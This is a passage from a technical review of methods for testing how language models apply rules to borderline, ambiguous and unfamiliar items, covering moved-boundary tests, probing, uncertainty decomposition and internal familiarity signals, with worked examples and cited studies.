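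Some of the directions were principal components, which are ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Accuracy improved with more examples, averaged over eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models did much better on the first, second, fourth and eighth components than on the 32nd, 128th or 512th. They could therefore infer new divisions from examples, but mainly along directions that already accounted for much of the variation between sentences.

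Those leading directions may still correspond to something familiar, such as topic or tone, so Xiong and colleagues say only that the design reduces the influence of familiar meanings. One could test for this by checking whether a classifier that sees only the text, or a person shown the two groups of sentences, can tell what separates them.

The models' answers most resembled those of a learner that averages the examples in each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the closer average. They were less like those of a learner that compares the sentence with every stored example. The averaging learner generalises without keeping separate answers, but it still classifies by similarity. Other simple learners classified more accurately from the same hidden states, so the models weren't using all the information in those states.

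This design also makes it uninformative to probe for the label at the layer used to define it. The label is a linear function of the sentence's hidden state there, so a probe could read it perfectly before the model had seen any examples. Evidence that the model has learned the division has to come from its answers or from changes that appear as it sees more examples. Xiong and colleagues found that the two classes became easier to separate in the last layer when learning succeeded, but that layer also has to represent the model's answer, which could produce much of the same separation.

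## Using borderline and ambiguous items

Nearly every coloured object so far has had one correct label under the rule in use. On such clear cases, a remembered label and a correctly applied rule give the same answer, and so do many slightly different rules. A model that accepts scarlet objects and rejects navy ones could place the boundary between "red" and "not red" almost anywhere between those two colours. Testing the model on unclear items shows where the boundary is. The model may also accept an unclear item on one occasion and reject it on another, which helps to separate its verdict from its description of the item.

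### Four reasons an item may lack a clear label

| Reason | Rule | Item | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's term is vague | Accept if red | A reddish-orange square | An exact limit for "red" |
| The rule's wording has two readings | Accept if red or round and small | A large red square | Brackets around "red or round" or "round and small" |
| The item's description is ambiguous | Accept if red | "Tavo was next to Brill when it was painted red" | Knowing which object "it" is |
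| The rule is silent | Accept if red, reject if blue | A green square | A further clause |

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the first two problems with "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply, and "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A term can have both problems, since even when "harmful" means emotional harm, it may be unclear how much distress counts. The third problem concerns only the description, since Tavo itself may be plainly red. A *borderline item* is one that the rule itself doesn't clearly settle, so the term covers only the other three problems.

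Strictly, a rule fixes the correct label for every input, so "accept if red" is a rule only if "red" has an exact boundary. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes the epistemic theory, on which vague words have precise boundaries that nobody knows, and supervaluationism, which considers many possible ways of making the boundary precise. Prototype theory instead grades items by their resemblance to a typical case. An experimenter can measure where a model switches from "reject" to "accept" without choosing between these theories, but has to choose one before calling the model's judgement of a reddish-orange square a mistake.

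Some cases don't fit the table. If three of five hearts are red, "the hearts are red" isn't true, but many people wouldn't call "the hearts aren't red" true either. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 100 scenarios of this kind, with "neither" as a possible answer. On average, the models chose "neither" for both sentences in only 5 per cent of scenarios, although they were nearly perfect on "all the hearts are red" and "not all the hearts are red". Stating the linguistic rule in the prompt raised one model's rate from 1 to 56 per cent but made another call both sentences false 99 per cent of the time. Offering a third answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, though these models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the result may not hold for larger ones.

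Disagreement between judges doesn't show which of the four problems caused it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles for the chatbot Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, instructions to read the wording in a particular way, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement. But an instruction to read a rule narrowly can either select one of two meanings or tighten a vague limit, so the improvement is consistent with either problem. A cleaner test would be to write out each meaning as a separate rule and see whether the disagreement disappears.

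### A graded series and a moved boundary

To locate a boundary, a researcher needs items that differ in small steps along one dimension. Suppose the coloured objects also have lengths, and the rule is "accept if longer than 5 cm". The usual description of the results is a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model accepts an object of length *x*. The midpoint *b* is the length at which it accepts half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. This rule is precise, so the curve for a model that applies it perfectly is a vertical step at 5 cm. A gentler slope reflects errors in judging length, or a vague rule such as "accept if long".

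In the *moved-boundary test*, the researcher changes the rule to "accept if longer than 7 cm" and presents the same objects again. The correct verdict changes only for objects longer than 5 cm and no longer than 7 cm, which are the conflict items. A signal that depends on the rule should therefore move its midpoint by 2 cm. With *k* = 2, the predicted chances of acceptance are:

| Length | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm |
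|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 5 cm | 0% | 12% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Longer than 7 cm | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 100% |

The model's judgement of the 6 cm object changes most. The small changes at 4 and 8 cm come from the curve's gentle slope and would disappear in a model that never misjudged length. A researcher can apply this test to a probe by running the cross-rule test from the 5 cm rule to the 7 cm rule and fitting the curve to the frozen probe's output. The midpoint stays at 5 if the probe reads only length or remembered verdicts.

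A shift of 2 cm isn't conclusive by itself. Adding a constant *c* to *k*(*x* − *b*) moves the midpoint to *b* − *c*/*k*, so with *k* = 2, a general bias of −4 towards "reject" also moves it from 5 to 7. Such biases do occur. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen model which of two circles was larger. When the circles were equal, the model chose the lower one only about 12.5 per cent of the time, according to the fitted curve. Testing several boundaries helps, because the midpoint should follow each one. Reversing the rule to "accept if shorter than 7 cm" also helps, because it should turn the curve upside down, which a constant bias can't do.

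If a model sometimes misjudges even very short and very long objects, the curve fitted to its judgements needs adjustable lower and upper limits, like the curve that *The Whole Warps the Parts* (2026) fits to people's size judgements. Otherwise those errors flatten the fitted slope and can move the midpoint.

The way a series is written can also create a false boundary. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that hidden states for numbers on either side of 10 or 100 are further apart than the numerical distance predicts. The effect appeared in all six models tested, including two that encode both "9" and "10" as single tokens, and was much weaker or absent at the control points 15 and 150. A length series that runs from 8 to 12 cm would therefore produce a jump in the hidden states at 10 under any rule. Lengths from 2.0 to 9.0 cm, all with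 one decimal place, avoid it.

Words are a riskier way to mark degrees than numbers. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku turned vague intensity words into numbers, it kept their broad order but lost the finer distinctions. A model may therefore distinguish fewer steps in a series such as "slightly reddish, somewhat reddish, fairly reddish" than the writer intended.

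### Moved boundaries in monkeys and language models

Mendoza, Méndez and colleagues (2018), in *Neural basis for categorical boundaries in the primate pre-SMA*, ran a moved-boundary test on two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether the interval between two flashes was short or long, and the limit changed between blocks of trials. An interval of 450 ms was long in the first block and short in the second. Some neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, which is involved in timing, reached their peak activity near the current limit:

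| Limit | Midpoint, first monkey | Midpoint, second monkey | Average neural peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 ms | 381 ms | 362 ms | 435 ms |
| 685 ms | 683 ms | 644 ms | 661 ms |
| 1,195 ms | 1,146 ms | 1,079 ms | 1,066 ms |

The neural peaks came too late for the shortest limit and too early for the longest, and the monkeys' midpoints erred in the same directions, which makes it more likely that the neurons were involved in the judgement. However, 73 per cent of these neurons showed the pattern in only one block, so largely different cells carried the boundary signal in each block. Each block also had its own set of eight intervals, so the midpoint could have moved because the range of intervals changed. A language model experiment can avoid this problem by using identical items under both rules.

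A brain-scanning study, *Feedback from human posterior parietal cortex enables visuospatial category representations*, retrained people to divide the same stimuli along a boundary perpendicular to the old one. Activity patterns in two visual regions then fitted the new boundary better. The evidence is weak, since the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in both regions (*p* = 0.054).

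Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, ran something close to a moved-boundary test inside language models. Their prompts contained a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They patched the hidden state at the last token from one prompt (the donor) into another. In the middle layers of three models, the resulting answer depended on whether the donor's number met the condition, even when the donor's rule had the two answer words swapped. Later layers carried the answer word instead.

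Thavarasa and Sukumar tested limits of 3, 5 and 7, but always patched between prompts with the same limit. Whether the condition was met therefore changed only when the number did, so the middle layers could have been representing that the number was large, not that it met the condition. They point out that the number's own position no longer mattered by those layers, but the model could already have copied the number to the last token. They acknowledge that patching between prompts with different limits would settle this. For example, 6 meets "greater than 5" but fails "greater than 7". If the state at the last token carries the outcome of the test, patching it from the second prompt into the first should change the answer, whereas patching in a copy of the number 6 should have no effect.

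### A boundary that moves with the object

A boundary can also move when it shouldn't. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured from 0 to 100 per cent of each line drawing and asked five vision-language models and 173 people what colour the object was. The drawings showed objects in their typical colour, such as a red apple, objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry, and plain shapes, which have no typical colour.

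People's answers hardly depended on the kind of object. The models judged shapes much as people did, but when an object had a typical colour, they usually named that colour at 20 per cent coverage, while people still answered "white" about 70 per cent of the time. Four of the models named the typical colour for 15 to 25 per cent of drawings with no colour. What the models had learned about objects such as apples evidently affected a judgement that should have depended only on the picture. Testing only one kind of object would have produced a good curve but hidden this effect.

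Nemitz and colleagues also asked models and people for the minimum coverage at which an object counts as coloured. GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases for objects with strong colour associations. The researchers' evidence for concluding that people, unlike models, follow their stated rules is weaker. People who stated their limit first gave an average of 60 per cent but behaved as if it were 33 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to people's tendency to overestimate coverage by 10 to 20 per cent, which would explain only part of it. When they used the limit estimated from people's behaviour instead, people followed their rules over 80 per cent of the time, but a limit fitted to someone's choices is bound to predict those choices fairly well. The stronger evidence of a difference is that the coverage at which models counted an object as coloured depended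 on the object, whereas for people it did not.

### One item with two verdicts

Suppose a model judges the same reddish-orange square 100 times under the colour rule, accepting it 60 times and rejecting it 40. A signal that only describes the square has the same value every time, so the best prediction from it is always "accept", which is right 60 per cent of the time. A signal that predicts 90 per cent of the verdicts must contain information beyond a fixed description of the square.

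In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, Charlton and Goris (2024) applied this logic to separate a judgement from the eye movement used to report it. Two monkeys judged whether a striped pattern leaned clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical and answered by looking at one of two targets. Each target's tilt showed which answer it stood for, and the targets swapped sides at random, so "clockwise" meant looking left on some trials and right on others. Some patterns were exactly vertical, so nothing in the image favoured either answer.

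Charlton and Goris decoded two signals from groups of prefrontal neurons, one for the chosen category and one for the direction of the eye movement. The category signal began to rise within 150 ms after the pattern appeared, usually before the movement signal. The order was similar for the vertical patterns, where a difference in the image can't explain it. Stronger tilts produced a stronger category signal on correct trials and a weaker one on errors, as expected if the signal reflects the evidence for the choice. The movement signal didn't vary with tilt in this way.

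The evidence that judgement comes before movement planning is stronger for one monkey than for the other. A model in which the two develop together fitted better in only 1 of 16 sessions for the first monkey, but in 8 of 13 for the second. The monkeys' expectations also affected the category signal. In blocks where clockwise patterns were more common, the signal often indicated clockwise before the pattern appeared. A signal that predicts the judgement of an unclear item may therefore reflect a bias that existed before the item appeared.

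The design also does not show whether the category signal represents the verdict or the apparent tilt, because the boundary was always vertical and only the way of answering changed. The coloured objects have the same problem, because if the square seems slightly redder on some occasions, a signal for apparent redness will predict acceptance. Reversing the rule to "reject if red, otherwise accept" distinguishes the two signals, since only a verdict signal would still predict acceptance.

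### Getting a language model to vary

A monkey can respond differently to the same image because its neurons are noisy. A language model, by contrast, computes the same hidden states every time it is given the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences, until it samples its first token. If it then samples "accept" in 60 runs and "reject" in 40, a probe at the last token of the prompt can't distinguish the two groups of runs and can at best estimate the 60 per cent acceptance rate.

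Variation must therefore come from the input or from sampled text. Kumaran and colleagues kept the strength of the visual evidence fixed and varied irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes. Among images with equally strong evidence, the models were more often correct when they preferred one answer more strongly. This preference was calculated from the scores of the two answer words, which also determine the choice, so the two always agree. Measuring the preference with an internal probe would be a more demanding test.

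A researcher can paraphrase a text prompt, which has the most effect on unclear items. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which requirements in regulatory texts a program could check automatically. Rewording changed Claude Opus's answer for 33 per cent of borderline requirements and 5 per cent of controls. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 7 per cent. But a model can be sensitive to wording and still respond to the rule. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), changes to the prompt affected models' judgements of whether someone had broken a rule, but the rule's text and purpose reliably influenced those judgements throughout.

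A paraphrase may change the item as well as the verdict, since "orangey red" may sound redder than "reddish orange". Putting a fixed description first and varying what follows, such as the order of the labelled examples, is safer because the description's hidden states stay the same. The order alone may still predict the verdict, so the probe has to outperform a classifier given only the order.

Sampling the model's reasoning keeps the whole prompt fixed, but once the model has written "this is close enough to red", a probe can predict the verdict from those words. It is more informative to compare how early the probe and a classifier that reads the same text can predict the final verdict.

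### Reference labels when people disagree

A probe for the model's verdict can use the model's own answers as labels, even on unclear items. Checking whether the model draws the boundary in the right place requires an outside reference, and the choice of reference depends on where the rule comes from. A company that writes a content policy can rule on its unclear cases. For an everyday word, the natural reference is how people use it. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), some judges interpret statutes this way, looking for the meaning that members of the public would give the text.

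*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that taking the majority label discards information when people disagree. If 51 of 100 people call one square red and 99 call another red, both get the label "red". The alternative is to keep the share of people who accept each item and compare that share with the model's probability of accepting the item. A small panel gives only a rough estimate of the share. With ten people and a true share of 60 per cent, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

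*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separates two ways of comparing a model with the shares of people who give each answer. One uses the variance *p*(1 − *p*) to check whether the model is less certain on the items that divide people. The other measures the distance between the two distributions. Both are necessary. If 90 per cent of people accept an item and the model accepts it with probability 10 per cent, the variance is 0.09 for both, although the model gives the minority answer 90 per cent of the time.

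Agreement among people also indicates how much agreement to expect from a model. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts and leading models chose between closely related dictionary senses. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.600 between experts and 0.551 between experts and models. The models' agreement with experts was only slightly lower than the experts' agreement with each other, though both were well short of perfect. With broader senses, the difference was no longer significant.

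Forcing models to answer yes or no on borderline items can make them look more different than they do on clear ones. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked models to classify 711 responses as aligned or misaligned with human rights, all of which people had labelled as only partly aligned. With the same prompt, ChatGPT judged 62.3 per cent misaligned, while Fanar judged 90.8 per cent aligned. Neither model is simply wrong, because the human label was "partly". Their logistic curves have different midpoints, which clear cases alone might not have revealed.

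A 50 per cent split between people can also have different causes. Half may read "red or round and small" one way and half the other, each certain of the answer. Or everyone may understand "red" in the same way but hesitate over a reddish-orange square. Distinguishing these cases requires the same people to judge many items, preferably more than once. If they read the rule differently, each person answers consistently and the group splits into the same two halves every time. When the term is vague, individuals change their own answers near the boundary, and the group's acceptance rate falls gradually as the squares become more orange.

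## Telling doubt about the rule from unfamiliarity with the item

A language model may accept an object half the time because the rule leaves the object's label open, or because the model has too little information about the object to apply the rule. An *unfamiliar item* is one the model has little information about, even if the rule clearly determines its label. The first problem needs a clearer rule, and the second needs a description of the object.

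### Four kinds of object

Suppose the rule is "accept if red or round and small". On the broad reading, this means accepting everything red, plus anything both round and small. On the small-only reading, it means accepting only small objects that are red or round. The two readings give different answers only for large red objects.

Suppose also that the prompt names an object without describing it, so the model has to remember what the object is like. A researcher has put descriptions of some invented objects into the training text and left others out. Crossing familiarity with clarity gives four cells:

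| | The rule settles it | The rule leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Tavo, a small red square that appears in hundreds of training sentences | Pell, a large red square that appears just as often |
| Unfamiliar | Dorv, a small red square that never appears | Lusk, a large red square that never appears |

An ideal model that gives the two readings equal weight accepts Tavo every time. It accepts Pell, which fits only the broad reading, 50 per cent of the time. For Dorv and Lusk it has to rely on how common each kind of object is. Of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size, five fit the broad reading and three fit the small-only reading. If all eight are equally common, the model accepts Dorv and Lusk 50 per cent of the time as well.

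A confidence score therefore separates Tavo from the other three objects but can't separate those three from each other. The model also has to treat Dorv and Lusk alike until somebody describes them, because it has no information about either.

Real models may show less doubt than the ideal one. A model that always takes the broad reading will accept Pell with full confidence, and one that rejects every name it doesn't recognise will seem sure about Dorv. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its hidden state lay near a direction the study associates with uncertainty.

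### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines both for language tasks. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, and more training data can't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more data can in principle reduce it. At first glance, Pell looks like a case of aleatoric uncertainty and Dorv looks like a case of epistemic uncertainty.

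The standard way to measure the two kinds is to imagine an ensemble of models that all fit the training data about equally well. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the verdict and *θ* the parameters of one model, the numbers that training sets. Then

*H*(*y* | *x*) = E[*H*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)] + *I*(*y*; *θ* | *x*)

The left side is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged answer, which is 1 bit for an even split between "accept" and "reject". The term E[*H*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)] is the average entropy of the individual models' answers, and researchers usually count it as aleatoric. The mutual information *I*(*y*; *θ* | *x*) measures how much the models disagree, and usually counts as epistemic. Two very different ensembles can have the same total:

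| Ensemble | Total | Average within models | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model accepts with probability 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half always accept, half always reject | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged answer is 50 per cent in both rows, so it can't reveal which ensemble produced it.

The labels can be misleading even when the whole ensemble is available. If none of the models has any information about Dorv, well-calibrated models will all assign 50 per cent, as in the top row. The formula then classes their doubt as aleatoric, although a single sentence about Dorv would remove it. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that treating one deployed model as the whole ensemble sets the disagreement to zero, so missing knowledge is counted in the aleatoric term.

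Training many large models just to measure their disagreement is rarely practical. According to Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, nobody has a tractable way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. They use variances instead, where *p* is the probability that one model accepts:

total variance = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*)

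The total is 0.25 for both ensembles in the table, and as before, it falls entirely in the average for one and entirely in the disagreement for the other. Grünefeld and colleagues then approximate Var(*p*) from one model, using the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the probability changes as the parameters change. This takes much less computation, but it describes only small changes around one trained model, so it could miss some disagreement between separately trained models.

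### Readings of the rule in place of models

The same formula works if the uncertain quantity is the meaning of the rule. Let *r* be the reading, and keep the model fixed:

*H*(*y* | *x*) = E[*H*(*y* | *x*, *r*)] + *I*(*y*; *r* | *x*)

Now the mutual information measures disagreement between readings, so it represents doubt about the rule. The average entropy is the doubt that remains once the reading is fixed. For the ideal model:

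| Object | Total | Average within readings | Disagreement between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pell | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Dorv or Lusk, without a description | 1 bit | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |

The last row comes from the acceptance rates of 5/8 and 3/8. Each has an entropy of 0.95 bits, and the small difference between them accounts for the other 0.05 bits. Unlike the confidence score, this decomposition separates Pell from the two unfamiliar objects.

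Adding more facts about Pell, such as its weight, age or owner, wouldn't reduce the disagreement between the readings. The model already has the information that Pell is large, red and square, and each reading gives a definite verdict from those facts. The extra facts change neither verdict, so the disagreement stays at a full bit. Stating which reading the rule's author intended removes the disagreement entirely.

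This example is also a problem for the usual definitions. Suppose a hundred models learned the rule from labelled examples that never included a large red object. Both readings fit those examples perfectly, so half of the models might learn the broad reading and half the small-only one. Their disagreement about Pell is then 1 bit, which counts as epistemic, and therefore reducible, under the formula for ensembles. But a million more examples of the same kinds would not reduce it, though a single labelled large red object would end it.

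*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that such cases exist in general. In its construction, the mutual information stays at log 2, or 1 bit, however much of the usual data the learner collects, but a single observation from another source reduces it to zero. So "epistemic" can't mean both "equal to the mutual information" and "the part that vanishes with more training data". Whether doubt is reducible depends on what kind of data the learner can collect.

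### Clarifying the rule and describing the object

An experimenter can sidestep the labels by adding a sentence to the prompt and seeing whether the doubt goes away. One sentence clarifies the rule, for instance "size matters only for round objects that are not red", which selects the broad reading. Another describes the object, such as "Lusk is a large red square". The ideal model's total uncertainty, in bits, would be:

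| Object | Neither | Rule clarified | Object described | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dorv | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Lusk | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

Every row has its own pattern. Lusk is the only object that needs both sentences, because describing it just turns it into another Pell.

The description has to cover everything the rule depends on. Telling the model only that Lusk is red lowers the total uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.81, and adding that Lusk is large raises it back to 1. A researcher who gave only the colour might conclude that ignorance of Lusk explained part of the doubt, when in fact the rule doesn't determine the answer for Lusk at all.

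A fall in entropy doesn't prove that the model understood the added sentence, because any sentence that pushes the model towards "accept" also makes it more certain. Clarifying the rule in both directions controls for this. The model should accept Pell under the broad reading and reject it under the small-only reading, and its verdict on Tavo shouldn't change. Irrelevant sentences of the same length, such as one about Pell's owner, control for prompt length.

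Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, automated the part of this test that concerns the rule. One language model writes several clarifications of an ambiguous prompt, and a model then answers each clarified version. Disagreement between the answers to different versions estimates the ambiguity. The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy of the answers within each version. Hou and colleagues call it epistemic and acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition.

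They tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to questions from AmbigQA, a dataset labelled for ambiguity. Disagreement between the answers to clarified versions of a question detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of the answers to the original question and 0.536 for an ensemble that varied the examples in the prompt. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised the AUROC to 0.898, so the model that wrote the clarifications caused much of the error.

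Their second dataset, AmbigInst, is closer to the two-by-two design because the ambiguity lies in the instruction. One instruction is to rearrange objects in ascending order, and the input is a table of the size, weight, date and price of a pen, a book and a laptop. The inputs are deliberately easy. Hou and colleagues dropped any input that had the same answer under every clarification, which is like keeping Pell and discarding Tavo. The AUROC was 0.813, or 0.967 with reference clarifications. However, the 15 ambiguous tasks and the 10 clear ones are separate tasks, so they differ in more than ambiguity.

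*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) proposes to infer the source of a model's uncertainty from its sampled answers, without changing the question. One-word verdicts would provide little evidence of the source here, because Pell and Dorv both produce an even split, so the model would also have to explain its verdicts.

### When ignorance distorts the estimate of ambiguity

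Clarification ensembles rely on the model's answers, which depend on what the model knows. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem epistemic leakage. If a model rejects every object it doesn't know, it will reject Lusk under both readings, so the answers agree and the rule seems to settle Lusk. Nahum and colleagues call this suppression. The reverse, inflation, occurs when two clarifications express the same reading in different words and the model answers them differently.

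In their alternative, a model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, without using answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Neither score is impressive, and most of the advantage came from AMBROSIA, a benchmark where models turn questions into database queries. Several queries can be correct for one reading of a question, so answers can vary even when the model reads the question the same way each time.

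The saving in compute is more convincing. On AmbigQA, the clarification ensemble used 645 output tokens and 6.2 model calls per question, while the simpler version without answers used 144 tokens and 1.9 calls. On AMBROSIA, they used 5,073 and 186 tokens respectively. For an experiment on a rule with two known readings, the researcher can write both clarifications by hand, so even the answer-based method needs fairly little compute.

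Nahum and colleagues support their account of leakage by measuring the correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Replacing the answer-based estimate of ambiguity with their own significantly weakened the correlation in 62 per cent of 32 comparisons. They treat the correlation as a fault because they think the two kinds of uncertainty should be independent. But they may not be independent in a collection of real questions, since a question about an obscure topic can easily be badly worded too. Two estimates computed from the same answers also tend to share errors. Only a design with equal numbers of items in the four cells makes ambiguity and familiarity independent from the start.

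A more direct test held the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the smaller Claude model's AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 4.2 points lower than the larger model's. On AMBROSIA, the larger model scored 3.1 points lower than the smaller one with one of the two answer-based methods. The estimates evidently depend on the answering model, though not always in the way one would expect from a simple lack of knowledge.

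With the answers left out, this method would measure as much ambiguity for Tavo as for Pell, because the rule has the same two readings whichever coloured object the prompt names. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that it counts readings even when they lead to the same answer. That may be useful in a conversation, where the difference could matter later, but an experimenter studying borderline items needs to know whether the readings give different answers for the item being tested. Unfamiliarity with an item can also affect the clarifications. If two objects were named "Tavo" and the model had learned about only one, its clarifications would miss the ambiguity.

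### Internal signals of ambiguity

If a model represents doubt about the rule separately from ignorance of the item, a probe might tell them apart without extra sentences. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Common uncertainty scores predicted a model's errors much better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether the score was low or high, as one would expect if the score mixes the two kinds of doubt. Adding predicted or true ambiguity labels improved the prediction of errors.

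They also compared ways to detect ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, a classifier that used a middle layer's hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.73, while no score computed from the sampled answers exceeded 0.55. The hidden state therefore contains information about ambiguity that the spread of answers doesn't. The classifier had almost no advantage on the other two datasets, scoring 0.60 against 0.59 on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence and 0.56 against 0.57 on trivia questions. Ambiguous questions in AmbigQA may also differ from clear ones in topic or phrasing, and the classifier can use those differences too.

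In *U-Space* (2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues looked for separate directions for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They began with published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, and sorted these into the four categories. They then used the J-lens, a method that estimates how hidden states affect the words a model goes on to produce, to find a direction in the hidden state for each word. For each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. Finally, they adjusted the four resulting directions to be exactly at right angles to each other.

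Because of that last step, the right angles are not evidence of whether the model distinguishes the four kinds of doubt. In a separate, more informative experiment, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts per category, matched except for the source of doubt. In one ambiguous prompt, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity. The matching prompt specifies which van. In an incomplete prompt, nobody recorded a handling charge, while in the matching prompt the charge is 85 pounds. They then averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's hidden state between paired prompts for each category.

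The vocabulary associated with these differences fits the categories. "Ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 tokens for the ambiguity direction, although the prompts contained no such words. Words such as "cannot" and "unable", in several languages, ranked highly for the incompleteness direction. Random directions produced no meaningful vocabulary.

Yet the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had pairwise cosines of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65. Moving a hidden state 1 unit along one of these directions therefore also moves it between 0.51 and 0.65 units along each of the others. A probe for one kind of doubt would respond to the others unless the researcher removed the shared part. Braun and colleagues also took these three directions from the point where the model finishes its written reasoning. By then the model may have written that the question is ambiguous or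 lacks a figure, and the directions could partly reflect those words.

The categories don't match the two-by-two design either. "Incompleteness" covers both information missing from the prompt and knowledge missing from the model, but the prompt pairs vary only the information in the prompt. A handling charge that nobody recorded is unavailable to every model, while Dorv's size is unknown only to models that weren't trained on text about it. Steering along the four directions made the models hesitate on simple questions, so the directions can affect behaviour. To test whether they have separate roles, one could check whether steering towards ambiguity produces questions about which reading applies, and whether steering towards missing knowledge produces questions about the object.

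### Internal signals of familiarity

The evidence for a familiarity signal is better. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) studied questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, to look for features that respond only to known entities or only to unknown ones.

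The best features were in the middle layers and worked across all four types of entity. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-entity feature to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Adding the unknown-entity feature made a small Gemma chat model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is a very strong intervention, though random features of the same strength served as a comparison. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights also greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it.

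*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) followed this up with four Polish models and a cleaner set of entities. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, the test used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the models produced any answer, a linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Simple measures of activity concentration also separated famous from obscure real names, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the signal isn't just a reaction to odd spelling. The number of tokens in an athlete's name gave an AUROC of at most 0.68.

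Probes trained on one type of entity mostly worked on the others. The large drops in transfer involved cities, where the prompt asked "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, transfer to cities recovered to at least 0.999. Without that check, the effect of the wording would have looked like a difference in how models represent places and people.

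However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about the person. Even the smallest model's familiarity signal was close to perfect, but under a strict standard it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of them. These scores are low partly because the standard made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit. The models also hardly ever expressed doubt. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

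In the two-by-two design, a familiarity probe therefore can't determine which row an object belongs in. A model may recognise Tavo's name but be unable to give Tavo's size, which the rule depends on. The researcher should ask about colour, shape and size separately, and count an object as familiar only if the model gets all three right. Invented names need checking too. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of made-up names.

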